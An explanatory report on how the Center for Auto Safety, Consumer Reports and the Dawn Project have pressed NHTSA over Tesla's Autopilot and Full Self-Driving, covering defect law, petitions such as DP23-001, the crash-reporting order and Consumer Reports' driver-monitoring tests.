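# How advocacy groups have pressed NHTSA over Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

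## The groups, Tesla's systems and what NHTSA can do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US safety standards for motor vehicles and can order manufacturers to recall unsafe ones. Since 2016, the year of the first widely reported death in a Tesla running on Autopilot, consumer and safety groups have pressed the agency to investigate, restrict or ban the company's driver-assistance systems. Some file petitions, some test cars and publish the results, and one buys advertising. What the groups can achieve depends on how regulators classify the systems and what powers NHTSA has over them.

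### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Level 2

Autopilot, the older of Tesla's two packages, has two features, according to Electrek (2026): Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which matches the speed of the car in front, and Autosteer, which keeps the car centered in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also changes lanes, follows a navigation route, handles intersections and roundabouts, and works on any type of road, including city streets, according to Tesla's support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. The driver still has to watch the road throughout. Tesla warns that none of the features "make your Tesla vehicle fully autonomous or replace you as the driver".

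That warning puts both packages in the same legal class. US regulators use a scale of automation from 0 to 5, drawn up by the engineering society SAE International. At Level 2, according to NHTSA, the system steers and controls speed together while the driver remains "fully engaged and attentive". At Level 3, the system drives and the human takes over when prompted. At Level 4, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, "a human driver is not needed", though only within limited service areas. The scale measures who is responsible for watching the road, not how many maneuvers the software can manage, so a system that can cross a city can be at the same level as one that holds a highway lane.

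Tesla no longer sells Autopilot on new cars in the United States. CBT News reported that on January 22, 2026, the company stopped including Autosteer as standard equipment on new US and Canadian vehicles but kept cruise control. A buyer who wants the car to steer itself now needs FSD, which Edmunds listed at $99 a month, by subscription only from mid-February. Cars sold earlier still have Autopilot, so NHTSA is still responsible for overseeing it.

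Tesla's product names have also drawn objections. California's motor vehicle department found in December 2025 that Tesla had used both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly. By February, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. In Europe, Tesla renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, noted that American buyers still see "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

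Tesla is also moving into cars that need no driver. Klender (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* that Tesla put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on sale in November 2026, with deliveries planned for December. The Cybercab is not a Level 2 car, and most of the pressure on NHTSA has concerned the cars people already own, in which FSD still requires supervision. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla aims to lift that requirement in the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its robotaxi zones.

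### The three groups

The Center for Auto Safety is a member-supported nonprofit founded in 1970 by Ralph Nader, whose criticism of the car industry had helped bring about federal safety law, and Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. The Center petitions for investigations and recalls, but its larger aim is binding rules. In testimony to a House subcommittee, its executive director, Brooks (2026), asked for mandatory driver monitoring (sensors and warnings that check whether the driver is paying attention) and public crash data.

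Consumer Reports, formerly Consumers Union, is a nonprofit membership organization founded in 1936. Subscriptions and donations pay for its work, and it buys the cars it tests. It has mostly asked for better safeguards and more disclosure. Consumer Reports (2016) told NHTSA that manufacturers must not oversell automated driving, and that systems without "appropriate checks on foreseeable use and misuse" can lead to deaths. Consumer Reports' *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee* (2026) called for independent verification of safety claims about driverless cars and a national database covering crashes and near misses.

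The Dawn Project is the youngest of the three groups and makes the strongest demand, which is to ban FSD from the roads. Dan O'Dowd, a software executive whose company sells to carmakers, founded it in 2021 and funds it.

### What NHTSA can do

Carmakers in the United States do not need government approval before they sell a new model. They test their own vehicles and certify that these meet federal safety standards. Tesla, for example, certified the Cybercab itself and began commercial service with a few of the cars in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the data behind the certification that same day, according to its case file, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

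Under a 1966 statute known as the Safety Act, NHTSA can write standards and require recalls. A standard binds every manufacturer, which is why it appealed to Jason Levine, then head of the Center for Auto Safety. *Are federal AV investigations a first step toward federal regulation?* (Pyzyk, 2021) quotes him as saying that a rule would cover "the entire universe of those features" and not only Tesla's. But standards are slow. NHTSA says it has traditionally written them only after a technology is developed and proven. It can require a recall without a standard, for any defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, so a group that wants something done about cars already on the road has good reason to call its complaint a defect.

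NHTSA looks for defects in owners' complaints, manufacturers' reports, news coverage and, since 2021, the crash reports that companies must file on Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) also lists testing data from consumer advocacy organizations as a source, so the groups can give the agency evidence without filing a formal petition. If the evidence points to a problem, the agency can open one of four kinds of investigation. The target times below come from NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

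| Investigation | Purpose | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | To decide whether to grant an outsider's request for an investigation | 4 months |
| Preliminary evaluation | To take a first look at a possible defect | 8 months |
| Engineering analysis | To examine the defect in depth, as the last stage before NHTSA seeks a recall or closes the case | 18 months |
| Recall query | To check whether an earlier recall fixed the problem | 8 months |

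Most cases start as preliminary evaluations. Investigators send the manufacturer a letter demanding information, study the answer, and then close the case, obtain a recall or upgrade the case to an engineering analysis. If the company still refuses to act after the investigation, NHTSA can formally determine that a defect exists and order a recall. The agency's target times are not binding. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), a critical audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, gives reason to doubt how consistently the agency follows its own procedures.

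A recall requires the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the defect for free. Tesla's fix is usually a software update that the car downloads at home, so a recalled Tesla may not need to visit a workshop. Declaring a recall still matters because it leaves a public record and gives NHTSA something to check later. In the fall of 2021, without declaring a recall, Tesla sent out an update to help Autopilot detect emergency lights in the dark. NHTSA asked the company why, according to *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022).

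### What counts as a defect

NHTSA (2016) gathered the case law in an enforcement bulletin on automated technology. Courts consider a vehicle defective when "normal operation" produces a significant number of failures, which means little more than a non-trivial number. The judgment depends on how often the part fails, how comparable parts perform, how much the part matters to safe driving and how bad the harm is. NHTSA can find a defect without knowing the engineering cause, and if it does know the cause, as it may with software, it does not have to wait for a failure.

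To justify a recall, the defect must also create an unreasonable risk, which is judged by the future crashes, injuries and deaths that are likely if nobody acts. The more serious the hazard, the fewer of these are needed to make the risk unreasonable. In a 1977 case about carburetors that caused engine fires, a federal appeals court accepted that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries could be too many.

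Normal operation includes some misuse by owners. In a 1975 case about wheels that broke on pickup trucks, General Motors blamed owners for overloading them. The court held that failures caused by owner abuse still count toward a defect if the abuse is reasonably foreseeable. The 2016 bulletin applies this reasoning to automation. Under the bulletin, a semi-autonomous system that lets the driver give up control, but does not adequately allow for an inattentive driver who must take it back, "may" be an unreasonable risk to safety. This closely matches what critics later alleged about Autopilot. However, the bulletin is guidance and does not have the force of law.

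The same crash can be blamed on the driver or on the system's design. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a section of Tesla's owner's manual, requires "a fully attentive driver who is ready to take immediate action". One view is that a driver who ignores this has misused the car and the software has not failed, because Tesla never offered it as a substitute for attention. The other is that a system that works well for hours at a time encourages drivers to stop watching the road, and a manufacturer that can foresee this has to design against it. NHTSA moved toward the second view in 2022, when it wrote during its Autopilot investigation that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect".

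The second reading leaves open how much monitoring is enough. At the time, Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, while General Motors used infrared cameras to watch drivers' eyes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Krisher that a driver can easily hold the wheel and be "completely disengaged from driving". Smith thought that eye-tracking could miss a wandering mind too. If he is right, no monitoring system fully solves the problem, and the argument is about what a reasonable manufacturer should do without a complete solution.

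### The "Level 2 loophole"

The Center for Auto Safety has a broader complaint, which is that the law draws its line in the wrong place. Brooks called this the "Level 2 Loophole". Laid out in steps, with one premise (the second) that the testimony leaves implicit, the argument runs:

1. State rules for automated vehicles, and the main federal bills before the House subcommittee in January 2026, apply only at Level 3 and above.
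2. A system's level depends on the role that its maker gives the driver. A maker that tells drivers to keep watching stays at Level 2, however much of the driving the software does.
3. Level 2 and Level 3 cars both depend on a human who can take over within seconds.
4. Over the past decade, Level 2 cars have figured in more deaths and injuries on US roads than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined.
5. No rule requires Level 2 cars to monitor drivers effectively or to limit where drivers can use the system.
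6. Therefore federal safety programs for automated vehicles should include Level 2.

The first premise has some independent support. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body that investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, said in a letter to NHTSA that much of the federal effort had gone to Levels 3 to 5, although there were lessons to learn from vehicles already on the highways. But the gap is narrower than the word "loophole" suggests, because defect law applies to every car at every level and the crash-reporting order covers Level 2 as well.

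The fourth premise is weaker than it sounds. There are far more Level 2 cars than cars at the higher levels, so a raw count of deaths shows where the harm has occurred but not which technology is more dangerous per mile. If anything, the case is stronger than the third premise suggests. A Level 2 driver has to notice problems without the alert that a Level 3 driver can wait for, which is a reason to care more about the Level 2 driver's attention.

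The standard reply is that special rules for driverless vehicles exist because nobody is at the wheel, whereas a Level 2 car has a licensed driver who is responsible for what it does. NHTSA took this position in 2022, when it said that every vehicle then available "requires the human driver to be in control at all times" and that all state laws hold the driver responsible. Tesla adds that supervision works, and reports seven times fewer collisions with FSD engaged than in Teslas driven without it. That is the company's own figure, and drivers choose when to switch the system on, so the miles driven with FSD may differ from those driven without it.

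The reply explains well who is to blame after a crash, but it explains prevention less well, since making drivers liable does not make them watch the road. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people really supervise a system that seldom needs them. Level 2 is a sensible dividing line if they mostly do, but otherwise the category assumes supervision that the cars themselves make less likely.

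### Three questions for judging a campaign

A campaign may get NHTSA to answer, to cite the group's evidence, or to do what the group asked, and it can succeed on one of these and fail on the others. The agency's own files often show which of these happened. The summary that opens an investigation has a line headed "Prompted By", and a petition case may list what the petitioner sent in.

On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, and it opened a file on October 9. The agency's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists "Defect Petition" as the prompt. It also mentions three links to video footage from the petitioner, though this doesn't show that NHTSA relied on the footage. The agency had not yet decided whether to grant the request.

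Even a clear yes to all three questions would not prove that the campaign caused the result. In September 2025 Senator Richard Blumenthal and others urged NHTSA to investigate FSD, and in October the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas. The timing suggests influence, but NHTSA also had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of its October 2025 dispatch. NHTSA might well have acted on those reports alone.

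Recalls are even harder to trace to a group's influence. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 formal investigations, often because manufacturers agreed to act after informal talks with its staff. A group's evidence could have come up in those talks without appearing in the public file, and a recall that closely followed a group's demand could have been agreed before the group made it.

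## Petitions and formal filings: the Center for Auto Safety and others

NHTSA can ignore an open letter or a press statement, but Congress requires it to grant or deny a formal petition and to publish its reasons for a denial.

### How a petition works

Section 30162 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement*, allows "any interested person" to petition NHTSA, so a private individual has the same right to file as a national organization. Petitioners can ask the agency to write a new safety standard for all manufacturers, through a petition for rulemaking, or to begin a proceeding that could end in an order to recall particular vehicles, through a defect petition.

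The petitioner must state facts they believe make the standard or order necessary and briefly describe the order they want. The U.S. Code does not require test results or a minimum number of complaints. NHTSA has 120 days to approve or deny the petition.

During that time, NHTSA's staff carry out a technical review. Under 49 C.F.R. Part 552, the head of the agency considers the review together with other "appropriate factors", which may include the agency's resources, its priorities and its chances of winning in court. NHTSA can therefore turn down a petition that describes a real hazard if its investigators have more urgent work.

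If NHTSA grants a petition, it must begin the proceeding promptly, but it may investigate and find no defect, or start work on a rule and never issue it. If it denies the petition, the U.S. Code requires it to publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

### Can a petitioner challenge a denial in court?

Courts generally cannot review NHTSA's refusal to investigate an alleged defect, a point the D.C. Circuit settled in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988). The Center for Auto Safety had asked NHTSA to reopen an investigation into alleged defects in Fords built between 1966 and 1979, and it sued when the agency refused. In 1987 a divided panel sided with the Center, holding that judges could examine both the agency's stated reasons and the evidence behind them. NHTSA asked for a rehearing, and the court reversed itself the following year.

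The court started from *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision under which courts presume that they cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. A court can review that choice if a statute or the agency's own regulation provides a definite standard to apply. The judges rejected the argument that the Safety Act ruled out review. But they found no usable standard in the petition regulation, because it let NHTSA consider its resources, its priorities and the likelihood of finding enough evidence, and a court had no way to decide how much weight each deserved.

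Chief Judge Wald dissented. The regulation then required NHTSA to grant a petition if there was a "reasonable possibility" that the requested order would be issued, and Wald thought judges could apply this test. Wald also noted that NHTSA had rejected the Center's petition for lack of new engineering evidence and had cited neither resources nor priorities. That argument is strong on the facts of the Ford case, but it would be harder to make now because the regulation's current wording, which dates from 1995, lists resources, priorities and the prospects of litigation as considerations.

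GAO, Congress's audit agency, also put NHTSA's petition denials among the decisions that courts presume they cannot review. However, the 1988 ruling concerned a refusal and did not address late answers. The statute sets no penalty for missing the 120-day limit, and NHTSA has missed it by years.

### The Center for Auto Safety's filings

The Center took its first complaints about Autopilot to agencies other than NHTSA. In May 2018, the Center and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate how Tesla marketed the system. In July 2019, the Center repeated the complaint to the FTC and to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

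The FTC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles were sensible places to take a complaint about advertising. NHTSA regulates vehicles, so a misleading name concerns it mainly if the name leads people to use the car dangerously. The FTC can act against a deceptive advertisement without proof that the car is defective. The California department licenses companies that make and sell cars in the state, and can threaten to suspend their licenses. In December 2025 it found that Tesla's product names were misleading, which was in substance what the Center had alleged. But the Center had sent its letter more than six years earlier, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

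The Center for Auto Safety's most detailed filing, *Petition for Rulemaking* (2018), went to NHTSA on October 19. In it, the Center and 267 named members asked for a rule requiring companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to give safety information to the agency and the public. The signatories included Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA. The petition defined automated vehicle technology broadly and named Autopilot, so the rule would have covered Tesla's driver-assistance systems as well as driverless prototypes.

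The Center based the content of its petition on a policy NHTSA had published in 2016, which listed 15 areas that a safety assessment should cover, including cybersecurity, crash protection, the conditions in which a system is designed to work and what it does when it fails. The Center wanted these voluntary assessments to become compulsory, with enough evidence in each area to show that the technology was at least as safe as vehicles that met existing federal standards. Where no standard existed, the company would have to show how it was protecting its passengers and everyone else on the road.

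Companies already testing would have had 90 days to file after NHTSA issued the rule. Others would have had to file 120 days before their first test on a public road. Each significant update would have required a new filing, and a company with no such updates would have had to confirm its existing filing every year. Everything except confidential business information would have become public immediately.

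In its petition, the Center argued mainly that voluntary disclosure had failed. Only a handful of companies had published anything, and the Center dismissed those publications, including Tesla's quarterly safety report, as "glossy advertising brochures". It accused NHTSA of waiting for "a body count" before acting. The Center conceded that mandatory disclosure would not by itself make the roads safe, but said it would give regulators the information they needed to keep unsafe technology off the streets and to write proper standards later.

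The requirement for updates would have been the hardest part for Tesla because it releases software so often. A company could reasonably object that frequent filings would slow safety improvements along with other changes. But an update can also introduce a fault into a very large number of cars at once, which is a good reason for a regulator to be told about it.

It is unclear whether NHTSA ever formally granted or denied the petition. The closest requirement it has since imposed is the 2021 crash-reporting order, which, like the petition's proposal, requires companies to submit safety data and covers both driver assistance and driverless cars. These similarities do not show that the petition led to the order. The order collects information after a crash, whereas the Center wanted evidence before a test began.

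The Center's later demands were less formal. In February 2020, when the NTSB concluded its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in California, the Center called for a recall. In August 2022 Ralph Nader, the Center's co-founder, urged NHTSA to order Tesla to remove FSD from its cars. Nader's fame brought press coverage, but a public appeal does not trigger the 120-day deadline, and NHTSA does not have to publish a reply.

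In January 2026 the Center for Auto Safety took its complaint about the "Level 2 loophole" to Congress. The main weakness of a petition for rulemaking is that NHTSA can decline to write the rule. The agency would not have that choice if Congress passed a law requiring one.

### Defect petitions about Teslas

Several people have used the defect procedure against Tesla. NHTSA's recent cases include the following.

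| Case | Allegation | Filed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP20-001 | An unidentified defect causes sudden acceleration | December 2019 | Denied, January 2021 |
| DP23-001 | The controls lead drivers to press the wrong pedal | March 2023 | Denied, March 2026 |
| DP23-002 | An electrical fault causes sudden acceleration | June 2023 | Denied, December 2026 |
| DP25-002 | Emergency door releases are hard to find and reach | November 2025 | Denied, 2026 |
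| DP26-010 | Robotaxis speed in active school zones | September 2026 | Due about January 21, 2027 |

The petitioners NHTSA has named are individuals. Brian Sparks filed the 2019 petition, according to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021). Kevin Clouse filed the one about door releases, and Costas Lakafossis, an engineer and accident investigator in Athens, filed DP23-001. None of these cases shows an advocacy group filing a defect petition over Autopilot or FSD, but NHTSA's summaries do not name every petitioner.

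A group might have good reasons to avoid the procedure. It would have to persuade engineers who can see Tesla data that the group cannot, and it could not appeal if they disagreed. A denial would also give Tesla an official statement to quote. When NHTSA denied Lakafossis's petition, it said that the conditions he described "do not indicate the presence of a safety defect".

#### Pedal errors: DP23-001

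Lakafossis (2023), in *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to recall all Tesla cars*, did not claim that the cars accelerate by themselves. He accepted that drivers press the wrong pedal and argued that Tesla's design makes the mistake more likely. Teslas with Autopilot software sometimes brake automatically even when a person is driving, he wrote, and over a few weeks this changes the driver's habits. His account of a typical crash runs as follows:

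1. The driver gets used to letting the car slow itself in traffic and when parking, and stops moving a foot to the brake.
2. While parking, the driver lifts off the accelerator but keeps the foot just above it.
3. The car brakes by itself.
4. The driver feels the car slow down and feels a pedal underfoot. From years of driving other cars, the driver associates this combination with the brake.
5. Worried that the car will not stop in time, the driver pushes harder on what is actually the accelerator.

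Lakafossis asked for a recall of every Tesla built since 2013 to add a software interlock that would require drivers to press the brake before the car could stop fully and engage reverse. He cited as precedent the interlock that makes drivers of automatic cars press the brake before shifting out of park. He wrote that NHTSA recommended that device in 1989, after an earlier wave of sudden-acceleration reports, and that it became mandatory in 2010.

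NHTSA opened its file on April 7, 2023, and closed it on March 18, 2026, almost exactly three years after the date on the petition. That is about nine times the statutory limit. The case covered 2,259,157 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives three main reasons for the denial:

- Most makers of electric cars use one-pedal driving, in which the car slows when the driver eases off the accelerator, so Tesla is not unusual.
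- NHTSA found only "a handful of collisions" that might fit the theory, and vehicle data showed that the cars had responded correctly to the driver.
- It knew of no evidence that the proposed interlock would have prevented them.

The small number of collisions is the best of these reasons, because a handful of possible cases among more than two million cars is weak evidence of a defect. The vehicle data is less persuasive as an answer to Lakafossis, who said that drivers stamp on the accelerator by mistake. A car that accelerates when they do so has responded correctly, so the data fits his account. NHTSA's closing summary also focuses on one-pedal driving and does not mention Autopilot or the automatic braking that Lakafossis blamed.

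NHTSA's next denial concerned DP23-002, a petition asking the agency to reconsider the 2021 case. According to NHTSA (2023), the petitioner argued that heavy demands on a car's 12-volt electrical system could have caused the incidents. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reported that the agency rejected the petition on December 4, 2026, and considered driver error the likely cause, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. Lakafossis had also started from driver error, but he and the agency disagreed about whether Tesla should have designed its cars to prevent it.

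#### Speeding Robotaxis: DP26-010

The petition about school zones concerns Tesla's driverless taxis, so the alleged speeding can't be blamed on an inattentive driver. NHTSA has so far listed four incidents and no crashes or injuries. Three of the four are social media reports submitted with the petition, and the fourth is probably the petition itself, so the total probably doesn't represent four separate instances of speeding.

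NHTSA's summary does not name the petitioner, but the agency has posted the petition on its website under ODI number 11766676. No decision had been reported by early December 2026. The 120 days run from September 23, and *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) puts the deadline at about January 21, 2027. Given its record with DP23-001 and DP23-002, NHTSA could easily miss it.

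NHTSA has to evaluate any valid petition, so opening a file does not mean that it finds the allegation convincing. News coverage can make such a file look more significant than it is, as when Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) uses the word "probe".

To open a file on the petition, NHTSA had to estimate how many vehicles it covered, and the agency put the number at 1,000. Lambert noted that Tesla does not disclose the size of its fleet and that this was the first federal figure he had seen, though he suspected that it included cars not yet carrying passengers.

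### The crash-reporting order

Outside groups and NHTSA get much of their evidence about driver assistance on the road from crash reports filed under Standing General Order 2021-01. The order requires companies to report certain crashes involving driverless vehicles or cars with Level 2 systems. A Level 2 crash can qualify even if the driver switched the system off shortly before impact, because the order covers any use in the preceding 30 seconds.

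The FSD investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025 shows why the crash-reporting order matters. Of the 58 incidents in the opening file, 44 came from complaints to the agency and 14 from what NHTSA describes as crash-order and media reports. Those reports accounted for 11 of the 14 crashes and 18 of the 23 injuries. Most of the complaints described cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road without hitting anything. The investigation would probably have looked much less urgent without the crash-order and media reports.

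In late 2024, Reuters reported that one of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended scrapping the order. Consumer Reports urged the incoming transportation secretary in January 2025 to keep and improve it. The department kept it but narrowed it. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car needed towing. They must still report it if someone dies or goes to a hospital, if the car hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deploys.

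NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order, which was what Consumer Reports most wanted. Consumer Reports had also asked the agency to address companies that fail to report crashes, but the new version did little about them. The group's campaign may have helped save the order, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

NHTSA later proposed to keep collecting the data for another three years. In comments dated May 4, 2026, Consumer Reports (2026) supported the extension but made two criticisms, one of them about secrecy. A company can claim confidentiality for the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Without these, an outsider may know that a crash happened but not how. Consumer Reports accepted that companies have genuine trade secrets, but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should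 rarely be among them.

The other criticism was that a company has to report only the crashes it has "notice" of. A carmaker that does not collect crash data from its vehicles may never learn of a crash. Consumer Reports cited two fatal crashes that the NTSB had investigated, both involving Ford's driver-assistance system, BlueCruise. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks after the crash. It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, when NTSB investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not set up that data collection to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to require any company technically able to monitor its cars to find and report their crashes.

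This gap also makes it risky to compare companies. Tesla's cars can send crash data back automatically, so Tesla is likely to learn of crashes that a manufacturer with less connected cars would miss. Part of any difference between their crash totals will reflect how well each company can detect crashes.

Even if companies reported every crash, the order would not show which system is safest, because it does not collect the miles driven with each system on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Suppose one company has 1,000 reported crashes over 2 billion miles and another has 50 over 50 million. The first has 20 times as many crashes but half the crash rate, at one every 2 million miles against one every million. If the second company had heard about only half of its crashes, its true rate would be four times that of the first.

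Even a correct rate can mislead if one system is used mostly on highways and the other mostly in cities, where the hazards differ. The 2025 change also removed some towing cases, so a later fall in reported Level 2 crashes could come from the new rules rather than safer cars. This limits how much the totals can support campaigners such as the Dawn Project, which has used crash counts in its case for a ban.

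Tesla's own safety statistics, the subject of a June 2026 letter from US senators, include miles driven. But Tesla chooses which crashes to count and which other driving to use as a comparison. An outsider would need crash and mileage data for the same cars on the same kinds of road to check Tesla's claims, and the crash-reporting order provides only the crash data.

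## Testing cars to press for a recall: Consumer Reports and Autopilot

Consumer Reports spent years testing Autopilot in cars it owned and taking the results to NHTSA. It focused mostly on whether the system makes sure that the driver is watching the road. Testing like this can find a weakness before it causes a crash, while crash reports reach NHTSA only after something has gone wrong.

### The 2016 demands and NHTSA's first investigation

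On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Model S, running on Autopilot, hit a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE16-007, on June 28. On July 14, Consumer Reports (2016) called on Tesla to disable automatic steering until an update could confirm that drivers kept their hands on the wheel. It said Autopilot let drivers take their hands off for minutes at a time. It also wanted Tesla to drop the name "Autopilot", and it asked NHTSA for mandatory safety standards and independent testing and certification.

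Consumer Reports had owned three Teslas by then, but it announced no track test to support these demands. Tesla replied that it relied on "real-world data, not speculation by media", and that drivers had covered 130 million miles on Autopilot with one confirmed death. That was weak evidence too, since a second death would have doubled the death rate.

In September 2016 Tesla changed Autopilot so that drivers who kept ignoring its alerts lost the feature for the rest of the trip. This gave Consumer Reports some of what it wanted, although Tesla still did not require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The federal investigation then under way also gave Tesla reason to act.

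NHTSA closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which covered 43,781 cars, concluded that no manufacturer had yet designed its automatic brakes to respond to crossing traffic. The trailer should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds. The agency called such a long distraction "uncommon, but foreseeable", and said that most of the crashes it reviewed had developed in under three or four seconds. It accepted that Tesla had considered how drivers might misuse Autopilot and had dealt with the risk. It treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the investigation.

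NHTSA also calculated that the number of crashes per mile in which air bags deployed fell by almost 40 percent after Teslas received Autosteer. But it counted all the miles driven before and after installation, whether or not drivers were using Autosteer. Only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation. An outside review, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim*, later disputed the figure. The reviewers had to sue the Transportation Department under the Freedom of Information Act to get the data.

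### From a fatal crash to a defect claim

In May 2019 the NTSB had just confirmed that Autopilot was on during a fatal crash that March, when a Model 3 hit a semi-trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. According to CollisionWeek's *Consumer Reports Says Tesla AutoPilot Needs Immediate Changes* (2019), David Friedman, Consumer Reports' vice president of advocacy, said that such crashes seemed to happen with some frequency in Teslas but not in other brands with similar technology. He made a more precise request than the group had before, asking NHTSA to investigate whether Autopilot was "the outlier it appears to be". If it was, he said, it posed an unreasonable risk and was defective.

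Friedman was using the terms of defect law. He did not have each brand's crash rate, so his comparison was a good reason to investigate but could not establish a defect.

Consumer Reports also wanted Tesla to restrict Autopilot to conditions where drivers could use it safely, and to find a better way to check that they were engaged. Both ideas followed recommendations the NTSB made after the 2016 crash. In its report on that crash, the NTSB questioned the use of "surrogate means", such as a hand on the wheel, to judge a driver's attention.

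The NTSB repeated its concerns after investigating a fatal March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. It attributed the crash to several factors, including Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction by a cell phone. In response, Consumer Reports called on NHTSA to make sure that every driver-assistance system checks that the driver is monitoring the road. The NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, and its use on roads it was not designed for, posed an unreasonable risk.

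NHTSA turned that request down. In a letter to the NTSB on June 22, 2020, NHTSA (2020) said that it had "not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted". It also rejected a recommendation that it develop a method to verify that Level 2 systems work only in the conditions they were designed for, which include speed, weather, lighting and type of road. Covering all those conditions in one test for the whole industry would be hard, because the systems differ widely and manufacturers can change them remotely, but that is a weaker reason not to investigate a single manufacturer whose system the NTSB had already criticized.

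### The empty driver's seat

Consumer Reports ran its best-known Autopilot test in April 2021, days after two men died in a Tesla in Spring, Texas. A local constable said he was almost certain nobody had been in the driver's seat. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the logs recovered so far showed Autopilot was not enabled. Consumer Reports (2021) tested whether its own 2020 Model Y would drive with the driver's seat empty.

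Jake Fisher, its senior director of auto testing, carried out the experiment on a closed half-mile track, with a colleague, Kelly Funkhouser, in the back:

1. Fisher sat on top of a buckled seat belt, because unbuckling it while moving would have switched Autopilot off.
2. He engaged Autopilot and used a dial on the steering wheel to reduce the set speed to zero, which stopped the car.
3. He hung a small weighted chain on the wheel to imitate a hand.
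4. He slid into the front passenger seat without opening a door, which would also have ended the session.
5. He reached across and turned the speed back up.

The Model Y drove up and down the track repeatedly, at no more than 30 mph, and gave no warning that the driver's seat was empty. Fisher and Funkhouser pointed out that Tesla could have used the weight sensor already in the seat to detect this. Consumer Reports then asked NHTSA to ensure that every car with this kind of driver assistance monitors the driver's eyes.

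One objection to the test is that Fisher had to defeat several safeguards on purpose. A driver who does the same on a public road is reckless, and a determined person can fool almost any safety device. Teslarati, a website that covers Tesla favorably, complained that Consumer Reports had offered no safety statistics for rivals such as GM's Super Cruise. Funkhouser said people might be able to trick other manufacturers' cars the same way if those cars did not monitor drivers.

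The objection is right that one demonstration on a track does not show how often drivers do this, and Consumer Reports said that its result gave no specific insight into the Texas crash. But the chain worked because the car was measuring force on the steering wheel, and a driver who rests a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone also applies force. The test is therefore more useful as evidence about how Tesla monitors drivers than as a warning about empty driver's seats.

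### What the later tests added

On May 27, 2021, five weeks after Consumer Reports published the test, a new Model Y owner posted release notes showing that the cabin camera could now detect inattention while Autopilot was on. Consumer Reports said this could be a major improvement and promised to test it.

It published the results that December. Drivers could still use Autopilot while looking away from the road and using a phone, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Cabin Cameras During Autopilot Need to Do Better* (2021). Autopilot and the test version of FSD also kept working with the camera covered. Covering a camera is still tampering, but looking at a phone is ordinary misuse that a manufacturer can easily foresee, so the December test bears more directly on a defect claim.

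Consumer Reports next put pressure on manufacturers directly by counting driver monitoring in its overall vehicle scores, starting in January 2022. Many people consult these scores before buying a car. It had tested systems from BMW, Ford, GM, Subaru and Tesla. It said an adequate system must reliably detect inattention, alert the driver and escalate its warnings if the driver does not respond. Consumer Reports' *Driver Monitoring Systems by Ford and GM* gave two extra points only to those two companies. Cars with driver assistance but without adequate monitoring would lose two points from the 2024 model year and four from 2026.

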